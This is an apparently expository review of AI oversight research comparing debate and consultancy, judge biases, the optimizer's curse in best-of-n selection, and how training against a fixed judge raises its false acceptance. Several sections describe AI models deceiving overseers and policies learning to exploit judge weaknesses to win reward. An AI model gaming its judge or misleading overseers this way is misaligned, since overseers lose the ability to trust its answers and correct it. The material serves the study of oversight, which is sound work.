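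Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy in *Open consultancy* (2024), disputed how the study had evaluated it. He intended the method as a way to get true answers from an AI that might be trying to deceive its overseers. In training, the AI's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its chosen answer being right. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, even a deceptive AI gets more reward by choosing the true one. After training, Roger would take the AI's choice as the final answer, without using the judge.

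Roger argued that letting a trained consultant choose which answer to argue for can work better than debate when judges are erratic. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's estimate varies a lot for reasons the AI cannot predict. In a debate, that random variation can decide the verdict, so the true answer wins only a little more than half the time. A trained consultant that knows the averages always picks the true answer, because it is more likely to convince the judge.

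Roger noticed in the 2024 results that, on tasks with nothing hidden, weak judges who heard an open consultant were no more accurate than when they answered alone. They would have been more accurate if they had simply trusted the consultant, so he concluded that their suspicion had cancelled much of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues then checked their code and found that a bug had selected the open consultancies by the answer the judge would have given alone, instead of the consultant's answer. The judges were therefore hearing arguments for what they already believed and had little reason to change their minds, which probably explains why their accuracy stayed the same.

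With the bug fixed, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini Pro 1.5 answering directly, and more accurate than in open debate. This makes consultancy look more accurate but worse as oversight, since the judges matched the consultant's accuracy by agreeing with it. Roger accepted that open consultancy cannot catch an AI's honest mistakes, and described it as a way to find out what an AI believes. Kenton and colleagues still wanted to measure the judge's own verdict because the consultant would get it as feedback in training. They agreed that a fairer comparison would let both debaters choose their positions, even if they chose the same one.

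### Two wrong answers

Elasky and Nakasako tried debates of that kind in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026). In their two-proposer format, two copies of a model each wrote a solution, then debated for two rounds. The judge assessed each solution separately and could accept both or reject both. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual grid puzzles, and BigCodeBench+, a coding benchmark that Elasky and Nakasako had repaired after finding broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 problems and ambiguous instructions in 208.

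One experiment compared debate with two other conditions. In one, two consultants each defended their own solution without responding to the other. In the other, the judge saw only the two solutions. As the judge on the coding tasks, GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after hearing two consultants and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, it rejected both 62% of the time with consultants and 11% of the time with debate.

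Hearing two consultants changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave without any arguments. Hearing a debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict less accurate. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons between them, no different in four and more accurate in one. These comparisons included versions with one proposer and a critic. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked at least as well as the other formats in nearly every case.

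Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A reply to Roger's proposal illustrates why this is often a good assumption. Someone could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational. A judge who heard the two arguments separately might accept both, but in a debate it has to choose one. Because exactly one of the claims is true, any reason to doubt one side is a reason to believe the other.

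That reasoning fails for two programs, since both can be wrong. Suppose that programs A and B each have an independent 50% chance of being right. If A's author shows that B crashes on an empty list, A still has a 50% chance of being right, but a judge that assumes one program is right would accept A. If B's author then finds a real bug in A, the judge should reject both programs, but with the same assumption it will compare the two bugs and accept the program whose bug seems less serious.

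Two copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same tasks. GPT-5-mini solved close to 84% of the coding tasks, so if its two solutions were independent, both would have been right in about 71% of rounds. Both were right in 82%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that when one solution was wrong, the other was also wrong almost nine times out of ten. Proof of a bug in solution B should therefore have made the judge much more suspicious of solution A.

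Another possible explanation is that judges tend to declare both solutions correct, as Elasky and Nakasako found in preliminary data. This habit is sensible when both solutions are correct in 82% of pairs, but it can't alone explain why the same judge rejected most wrong solutions when it saw them without a debate. The debaters also may not have attacked each other seriously. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports abandoning the use of two proposers because a debater judged only on its own answer has no incentive to engage with its rival's. A judge might then take the rivals' failure to find bugs as evidence that there were none. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but both would lead the judge to accept too many solutions.

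Debate did better with a single proposer and a critic. On ARC-AGI, Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5-mini write four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one, without changing the answer. The judge's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. This was the only comparison in which debate won. On code, choosing among speeches in the one-proposer format slightly favoured consultancy.

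### When a critic helps

The same researchers, joined by Naman Goyal, then dropped the second proposer, kept the critic and used stronger models. Elasky and colleagues tested five debater-judge pairs on code and logic, and the web article added three pairs on maths. The table shows the judges' macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers. "Author's defence" in the table means open consultancy.

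| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Author's defence | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
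| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The web article reports five pairs where debate beat consultancy: both on logic, the strongest pair on code, and two on maths. In only four did debate also beat the judge that saw only the answer. The exception is gpt-oss on maths, where debate only made up for the harm done by the author's defence of its answer. On maths, that defence lowered macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points for all three judges. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that it had led judges to agree with wrong answers.

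In the published figures for Qwen3.5 on code, 73.7% of the author's answers were correct. The judge accepted 86.4% of the answers after consultancy and 79.0% after debate, so debate reduced the estimation bias from 12.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Combined with the macro-F1 scores, these figures imply that the false acceptance rate fell from about 62% to 33%, while the false rejection rate stayed near 5%.

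A reader of the web article who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who say yes and no about equally often. A judge guessing at random scores higher if it splits its guesses evenly than if it nearly always says yes, and consultancy makes judges say yes more. In reply, the researchers calculated that random guessing at the acceptance rates above would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so this effect accounts for only about one point of the 14-point gap between the two. Plain accuracy also rose in all five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

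Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The first is that the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. Otherwise the judge gains nothing from listening to the critic. Every debater they tested was better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60 to 74% of the problems and classifying 76 to 91% of answers correctly. But this did not always make the critic better than the judge. On code, gpt-oss's critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the weaker Qwen pair was better by only 0.7 points.

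The best evidence for this condition comes from a test in which Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge, giving the same code transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. With the answer alone, its macro-F1 was 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller judge. After a full debate, the two were almost equal, at 0.837 and 0.833. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge needed the critic less.

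The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claim. If a critic reports that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program on that input or just note that the critic found a problem and the author disagrees. Elasky and colleagues looked through samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own derivation. In the three pairs that benefited on code and logic, the judge had done so in 78 to 100% of the sampled verdicts in every format. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 67% when it saw only the answer to 16% when it also saw a critique, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 61% to 25%.

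There is less evidence for this condition. The reviewers calculated these rates only for verdicts that were right, so the rates do not show whether judges also checked the claims that misled them. In the web article, Qwen3.5-35B's recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges accepting a better classifier's verdicts without properly checking them. Even a judge that writes out a derivation can still reach the same verdict as the critic.

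Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate did not help, so the experiments cannot show whether either would be enough alone. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call the first condition a well-supported hypothesis.

Checking only helps if the judge can do it. According to the web article, the weaker judges made basic arithmetic mistakes when they tried. This may explain why, in the 2024 experiments, asking judges to reason step by step before answering tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. Kenton and colleagues guessed that weak judges had relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

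Rebuttals had almost no effect. On the pairs that benefited on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Adding a second advocate did not help either. When two consultants each wrote and defended their own program, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points, and Qwen3-4B's fell by 5.6. These results concern single verdicts from models not trained to debate, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

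### Answers from similar models

A judge may overrate an answer because a model like itself wrote it. Kenton and colleagues measured how persuasive different debaters were by how often they won, using Elo ratings like those in chess. With both Gemini judges, GPT-3.5's rating was lower than its general ability would suggest. They speculated that the judges preferred text from their own model family, which would extend a finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that models favour text they wrote themselves. This is weak evidence, since GPT-3.5 may have been worse at debating than at other tasks.

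Elasky and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same family, such as Opus judging Opus. The judge saw the same answer in every format, so a preference for its family's style is unlikely to explain the differences between debate and consultancy, but it could still have raised acceptance in every format.

Shared blind spots may matter more than a preference for style. A reader of the web article pointed out that a critic from the judge's family might understand the judge well but overlook the same mistakes. The researchers thought the shared oversights were more likely and said they would test pairs from different families. Having another family's model rewrite an answer should remove a preference for its style, but if the author, critic and judge all misread a maths problem in the same way, the rewritten answer will still look right to them.

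### Which way the errors push

Before any training, errors that raise estimates are the most common in these experiments. An author's unopposed defence and a debate between two wrong answers both raise estimates, and the wording of the judge's instructions can too. On code, Elasky and colleagues had told the judge to work through an example and to treat the author's defence as biased, but to reject an answer only if it could name a failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. When they removed all four instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774. Its score after debate barely changed, so debate's advantage halved to 7.3 points.

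Elasky and colleagues suggest that the sceptical instructions had made the judge reject right answers, but the error rates implied by their figures do not fit this explanation well. The judge was rejecting about 5% of right answers, and eliminating those errors would have raised its macro-F1 to only about 0.73. At least part of the improvement must have come from accepting fewer wrong answers, perhaps because the judge no longer accepted doubtful ones.

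Some errors do lower estimates. In a sample of debates where the author and critic agreed that a program was right, Qwen3.5-35B had rejected it after inventing a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake. Opus 4.5 rejected many right answers to the logic puzzles when it saw only the answers. Adding a critique raised its acceptance of right answers by 33.3 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of these puzzles itself, and Elasky and colleagues think it tended to disagree with answers it could not have found. But Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%, tended to accept too many answers. A judge's weakness at a task therefore doesn't predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low.

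The effect of other errors depends on the protocol. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favoured whichever answer came first or second, more so in debate than in consultancy. If the order is random, this makes individual verdicts less reliable but doesn't change the average estimate. But in the proposer-critic experiments, the judge always read the critic's speech after the proposer's from the same round, so a preference for the last speaker would lower estimates whenever the critic disagreed. Judges also prefer longer answers, which helps whichever side writes more, and training can exploit this preference.

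A judge that relies on a critic takes on the critic's errors. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics agreed with wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones, so their errors mostly raised the judges' estimates.

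## Why choosing the best-rated answer makes estimates too high

An overseer whose ratings are unbiased across all answers can still overrate the ones it selects. If it rates ten answers to a question and keeps the highest-rated one, that answer is probably better than average. But its rating is probably also too high, because an error in an answer's favour makes it more likely to be selected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for people who rank options by estimated value. In its example (quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is, on average, 0.85 too high.

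### The best of ten answers

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if quality and error are both normally distributed. Let *q* be an answer's true quality and *z* the overseer's error, so the overseer's estimate is *s* = *q* + *z*. Suppose *q* and *z* are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The overseer's errors then average out to zero over many answers.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. The winning estimate therefore averages 1.539 × 1.414 = 2.18.

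The overseer chooses only by the sum of *q* and *z*. Because the two have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given sum on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore 1.09, and the overseer overrates it by 1.09 on average.

If the variances differ, the split follows them. For an average quality of μ,

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

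*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this for normal errors and shows that it holds approximately for errors confined to a narrow range. The fraction is close to 1 when answers differ greatly in quality and the overseer's errors are small. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulations that expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move further apart.

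The overseer can correct for this with what statisticians call shrinkage, moving each estimate towards the average by the fraction the formula gives, here one half. The winner's estimate then falls from 2.18 to 1.09, which matches its expected quality. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind and describe them as "disciplined skepticism". Calibrated estimates in effect already include this adjustment. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction doesn't change their order, so the overseer still chooses the same answer but judges its quality more accurately.

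With random errors like these, drawing more answers on average increases the overseer's overestimate but also improves the quality of the chosen answer. The highest-rated of 100 answers has an expected estimate of 3.55 and an expected quality of 1.77.

A judge that gives only yes/no verdicts also overrates the selected answers. In the earlier example where half of all answers are right, Wang's judge has a bias of only one percentage point across all answers. Suppose a developer draws ten answers and keeps one that this judge accepts. If the judge's errors on the ten are independent, it almost always accepts at least one, but only 40 of every 51 accepted answers (78%) are right. The bias among the chosen answers is therefore about 22 points. Drawing more answers doesn't raise the 78%, because the judge cannot rank the answers it accepts.

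### Agreement across questions and choice within one

A perfect overseer would pick an answer with an expected quality of 1.54 from the same ten, so the noisy overseer gets 71% of the possible gain. In the normal model, this fraction always equals the correlation between the overseer's estimates and true quality, which is 0.71 here. To predict how well a judge will select, developers need to measure that correlation among answers to the same question, rather than across a large set of answers to different questions.

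In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate answers from 0 to 100 for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a reference score. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-rated answer achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Landesberg calls this measure recovery. GPT-5 found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

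The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. A judge that could only recognise easy prompts would agree with the reference scores fairly well overall, but could not tell which of four answers to the same prompt was best.

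Judges also look more reliable on test sets with many obviously bad answers than they are when choosing between several serious attempts by one model. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, which made the choice between them random. Asking the judge to compare the two answers directly reduced ties to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on the same pairs. This gain did not carry over to choosing among four answers. In a separate test, comparing every pair lowered recovery from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and, on only 40 prompts, from 80% to 69% for GPT-5.

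Landesberg repeated the main test with five other judges on 500 prompts. Their within-prompt correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, and their recovery ranged from 19% to 69%. Each judge's recovery was within six percentage points of the normal model's prediction. Recalibrating the judges' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected from the effect of shrinkage.

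The reference scores in these tests are imperfect measures of quality, and most of the answers came from different models or prompts. Developers usually apply best-of-*n* to fresh answers from a single model. In a pilot that did this with four answers per prompt, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, though the exact recovery figure is unreliable because the pilot had only 24 prompts. Recovery was 30% on 512 maths questions with definite answers, so the problem also occurs when quality isn't a matter of taste.

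### When better ratings mean worse answers

All these judges did at least slightly better than picking at random. But selection can also make answers worse, even when the judge does not err often.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but always get the highest estimate. Half of the remaining answers are right, and the judge rates all of these above the other wrong answers. The judge misjudges only 1% of answers, but it picks an overrated one whenever the batch contains any. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a batch of *n* answers, or 63% for a batch of 100. The table compares this judge with the one whose errors are random.

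| Answers drawn | Random errors: winner's estimate | Random errors: winner's quality | Overrated 1%: chance of picking one | Overrated 1%: chance the pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

When the judge overrates 1% of answers, accuracy rises until the batch reaches six answers and then falls. Before the batch reaches 100, accuracy drops below 50%, which is what a random pick would achieve, yet the judge's estimate of its pick never goes down. A developer who tested this judge on a few hundred unselected answers might see only two or three mistakes and consider it safe.

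Errors unrelated to quality can also undo the benefit of selection if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. When quality follows the normal distribution used here, about one answer in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. If errors follow Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model, about one error in 130 exceeds 5. A very high estimate therefore most likely comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error. As the batch grows, the highest estimate keeps rising, but the expected quality of the chosen answer rises at first and then falls back towards the average.

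As long as the judge's errors are unrelated to quality, a better answer is always more likely to be selected than a worse one, so selected answers are on average at least as good as a random pick. If they are worse, the judge must be giving its largest overestimates to bad answers. A drop in quality below the average of unselected answers is therefore more informative than a gap between estimated and actual quality, which random error alone would produce.

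Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement of this rise and fall, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true score, which the study calls the gold score. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the large model's preferences, and used them as the overseer. As they selected answers for higher scores from a small model, the gold score rose and then fell.

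They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the model's usual one. For best-of-*n* it can be calculated exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest batch in the study. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows the curve

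$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls from then on. Gao and colleagues chose this form using batches of up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the loss. A larger model writing the answers made almost no difference to the gap between estimated and gold scores.

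Random error of the kind in Gao and colleagues' formula could explain why the reward model's scores exceed the true scores, but not why the true scores fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, because this was true for the lengths it saw in training, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They doubt that their models were capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warn against extrapolating to models that are.

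*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' work as the closest earlier measurement. That earlier work's main limitation for oversight is that it used one model in place of the truth, so it left out any errors people make about their own preferences.

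### Selecting answers that survive criticism

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* to test whether a critic prevents the fall. In earlier debate experiments, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had selected persuasive arguments and measured the judge's accuracy. Arcadia instead selected among solutions and measured how many of the selected ones were right. This is closer to the purpose of training, where a judge that isn't very accurate can still improve a model as long as its scores favour right answers on average.

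For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution, then 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced a tree of 50,000 complete debates and cost about $500 per question. As in Wang's experiment, a solution's score came from the relative probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no".

Arcadia could then calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more text. Suppose the pool has *N* answers, and *r* is an answer's rank, with *N* for the highest score. If someone draws *n* answers from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the probability of ending up with that answer is

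$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above the answer. The subtracted term is the probability that every draw ranks below it, in which case the answer was never drawn. In a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of being chosen with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty.

With a critic, the calculation starts at the ends of the tree and works back. For each solution, the same formula with the ranking reversed gives the most weight to the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The solution's value is the weighted average of these scores. The formula then uses these values to assign probabilities to the 50 solutions, and the proposer's accuracy is the total probability of the correct ones. A round of rebuttals adds another stage, which favours the rebuttals that raise the score. Arcadia could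 therefore set the selection pressure separately for the proposer, the critic and the rebuttals.

The questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step). In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote everything and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. Arcadia picked questions Sonnet had solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts, so that accuracy could rise or fall.

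Without a critic, choosing the best-rated of twenty answers instead of taking a single one raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, the judge's average score for the selected solutions (the win rate) rose while accuracy fell. Random error is a poor explanation, because accuracy fell below that of an unselected solution. The judge must have preferred wrong programs to right ones on at least some questions.

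Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both the programming questions and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles, but on the proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate. To test whether the extra text alone explained the gains, Arcadia let the proposer use as much text for thinking as the longest debate would have taken. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

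These gains came from unselected critiques. Neither choosing the most damaging of ten critiques nor selecting rebuttals changed the proposer's accuracy by more than the margin of error. Arcadia doesn't claim that selecting critiques is useless. Stricter selection bases the estimates on fewer critiques and makes them noisier, so the method could have missed a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

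On five of the ten programming questions, the critic did seem to help more when selected, mainly by finding an input on which the program fails. In one published example, a wrong program for a random walk on a star-shaped tree kept a score of 0.59 after a weak critique and dropped to 0 after a strong one. Both critiques test the program on a star with two arms of length 1, for which it outputs 6. The correct answer is 5, so the program does fail. The weak critique miscalculates the answer as 6 and finds no error, while the strong one miscalculates it as 4. The judge reached the right verdict without catching the strong critique's mistake, and a similar mistake about a correct program might have persuaded it just as easily. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques is therefore also subject to the optimiser's curse, since a critique can score well by being misleading.

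A follow-up analysis in the discussion of Arcadia's write-up offers another explanation for the null result. Even the unselected critic's score was an average over many critiques, which removes much of the random error in any single critique. According to the follow-up, this averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques and rebuttals, and favouring the most hostile critiques added little except in the programming debates with rebuttals. If so, part of the apparent effect of an opponent comes from the estimate being less noisy.

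The main results come from 28 questions, ten of them in programming, so the averages could change considerably with a different choice of questions. But the general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions drawn more randomly. Letting the judge reason before answering made little difference, although it raised accuracy when there was no critic. The debaters could not reason privately, which probably weakened the critics. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Because Arcadia selected answers separately within each question, the experiment cannot detect tricks that fool the judge on every question, which a model could learn in training.

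### Softer selection in an image experiment

Another 2026 experiment compared consultancy and debate using images instead of text, with pressure varied in small steps. It updates a small test from the original 2018 debate proposal. The judge is a small neural network that assigns an image to one of ten classes after seeing only 4 of the image's 36 cells. In the experiments described here, the researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen cells and then froze it, so its training never included cells chosen to persuade it.

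The consultant sees the whole image, names a class, and shows the judge four cells chosen to make the judge as confident as possible in that class. In debate, the first player names a class and the two players take turns choosing cells, with the second trying to lower the judge's confidence. The players are procedures that search every possible game and always find the best move. The main measure is selection accuracy, the share of images for which the consultant or first player names the right class. The players choose their moves without regard to which class is right, so they name the right class only if it is the easiest to defend.

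To vary the pressure, the researchers used quantilisers, which pick at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best 10%, instead of always taking the best one. If the fraction is *f*, no option is more than 1/*f* times as likely to be picked as under random choice, which limits how often a quantiliser picks a rare, badly overrated one. In the example where 1% of answers are overrated, a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% chooses one of them 10% of the time, however many answers are available. Best-of-ten chooses one 9.6% of the time.

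An image has 58,905 possible sets of four cells. For each class, the quantilised consultant ranks these sets by how confident they would make the judge in that class. It names the class with the highest average confidence over its top fraction of sets, then shows the judge a random set from that fraction. With the strictest selection, it uses only the most convincing set. With no selection, it names the class that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 sets. On handwritten digits, this average already gives the right class 93.5% of the time, whereas the judge is right 60.6% of the time from one random set.

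The researchers used three image collections, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form that removes the simplest statistical differences between classes. The table shows selection accuracy without selection and with the strictest selection, for the version of debate in which players alternate single cells.

| Images | No selection | Consultancy, strictest selection | Debate, strictest selection |
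|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy's accuracy fell almost steadily as selection became stricter, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. The more freely the consultant could search, the more often it found four cells that made a wrong class look convincing. Debate's accuracy stayed close to its starting point, and with the strictest selection it was 4.8 to 22.9 points above consultancy's.

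However, debate at its best setting with equally strong players beat consultancy without any selection by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The researchers identified that setting from the same test results, so these margins may be slightly too high. The judge recognised no more than 50% of the original photographs under either protocol, but could have recognised about 70% with ideally chosen cells.

The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the first player away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, and did little to help the judge find the right answer. When they trained the judge on cells that the players had chosen, consultancy did about as well as debate. They also caution that averaging over random evidence works unusually well for images, because most sets of cells are weak evidence for the right class. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question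 about it, so an overseer working with text may have no comparably good starting point.

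## What training against a judge without a critic does to its errors

Training against a judge changes the model itself, whereas best-of-*n* selection only chooses among answers the model would have given anyway. A mistake that fools the judge in one answer out of a thousand can therefore end up in most of the model's answers after training. The judge stays the same, but its error rates change because they depend on which answers it judges.

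### How the loop changes the judge's error rates

Each training step makes the policy more likely to produce the answers that the frozen judge scored above their group's average. The updated policy then answers new problems, and the judge scores those answers. After a hundred steps, the answers may differ quite a bit from the ones developers used to measure the judge's error rates.

Training can raise the false acceptance rate even if the judge treats each kind of mistake exactly as before. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the policy's clumsy mistakes and 70% of its fluent ones. If 80% of the wrong answers are clumsy at first, the false acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 22%. Fluent mistakes earn more reward, so training makes them more common. Once they make up 80% of the wrong answers, the rate is 58%.

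Many of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. With eight answers and yes/no verdicts, each accepted answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where *q* is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. The weight is 2.47 if the judge accepts one answer and 0.35 if it accepts seven. A false acceptance therefore has the most influence on hard problems, where few right answers compete with it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared 12 pairs of training runs, each with one run on hard problems and one on easy problems. In seven pairs, the policy learned to exploit the judge on the hard problems only. In no pair did it do so on the easy problems only.

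A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. The same study therefore multiplied how often the policy gave each type of bad answer by how often the judge accepted that type. For example, if a policy writes 256 answers per step, a type that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A type that makes up 1% and passes 90% of the time earns only 2.3, so the policy should learn the more common type first. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product. In six of those runs, this was also the type the judge accepted most often. The researchers had to plant the bad answers through fine-tuning, because before that the policy gave them only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts. The results therefore show how a policy comes to exploit a weakness it has already found,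 but are weaker evidence of how often that happens naturally.

### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

Wang measured these changes without planting anything. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions and then trained on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. On 200 other problems, with each model always choosing the most probable next token, the smaller policy initially solved 33% and the larger one 61%. The eight judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four training runs each.

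Wang set the acceptance threshold so that 80% of right answers passed it before training, then kept it fixed. The threshold could be low, such as 0.24 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge, so the judge may have rated an "accepted" answer as probably wrong.

The judges started with false acceptance rates (FPR) between 16% and 56%, so Wang compared them using the "fooled fraction":

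$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

Here FPR₀ is the rate before training. The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 7-billion-parameter judge initially accepted 22% of the larger policy's wrong answers and later 54%. That is a rise of 32 points out of a possible 78, so the fooled fraction is 0.41.

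The table shows results for the smaller policy with three Qwen2.5 judges. Acceptance and accuracy come from the 200 test problems. The fooled fraction comes from the answers the policy wrote during training steps 101 to 150.

| Judge's parameters | Accepted at start | Accepted at step 150 | Right at start | Right at step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% | 0.98 |
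| 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 |

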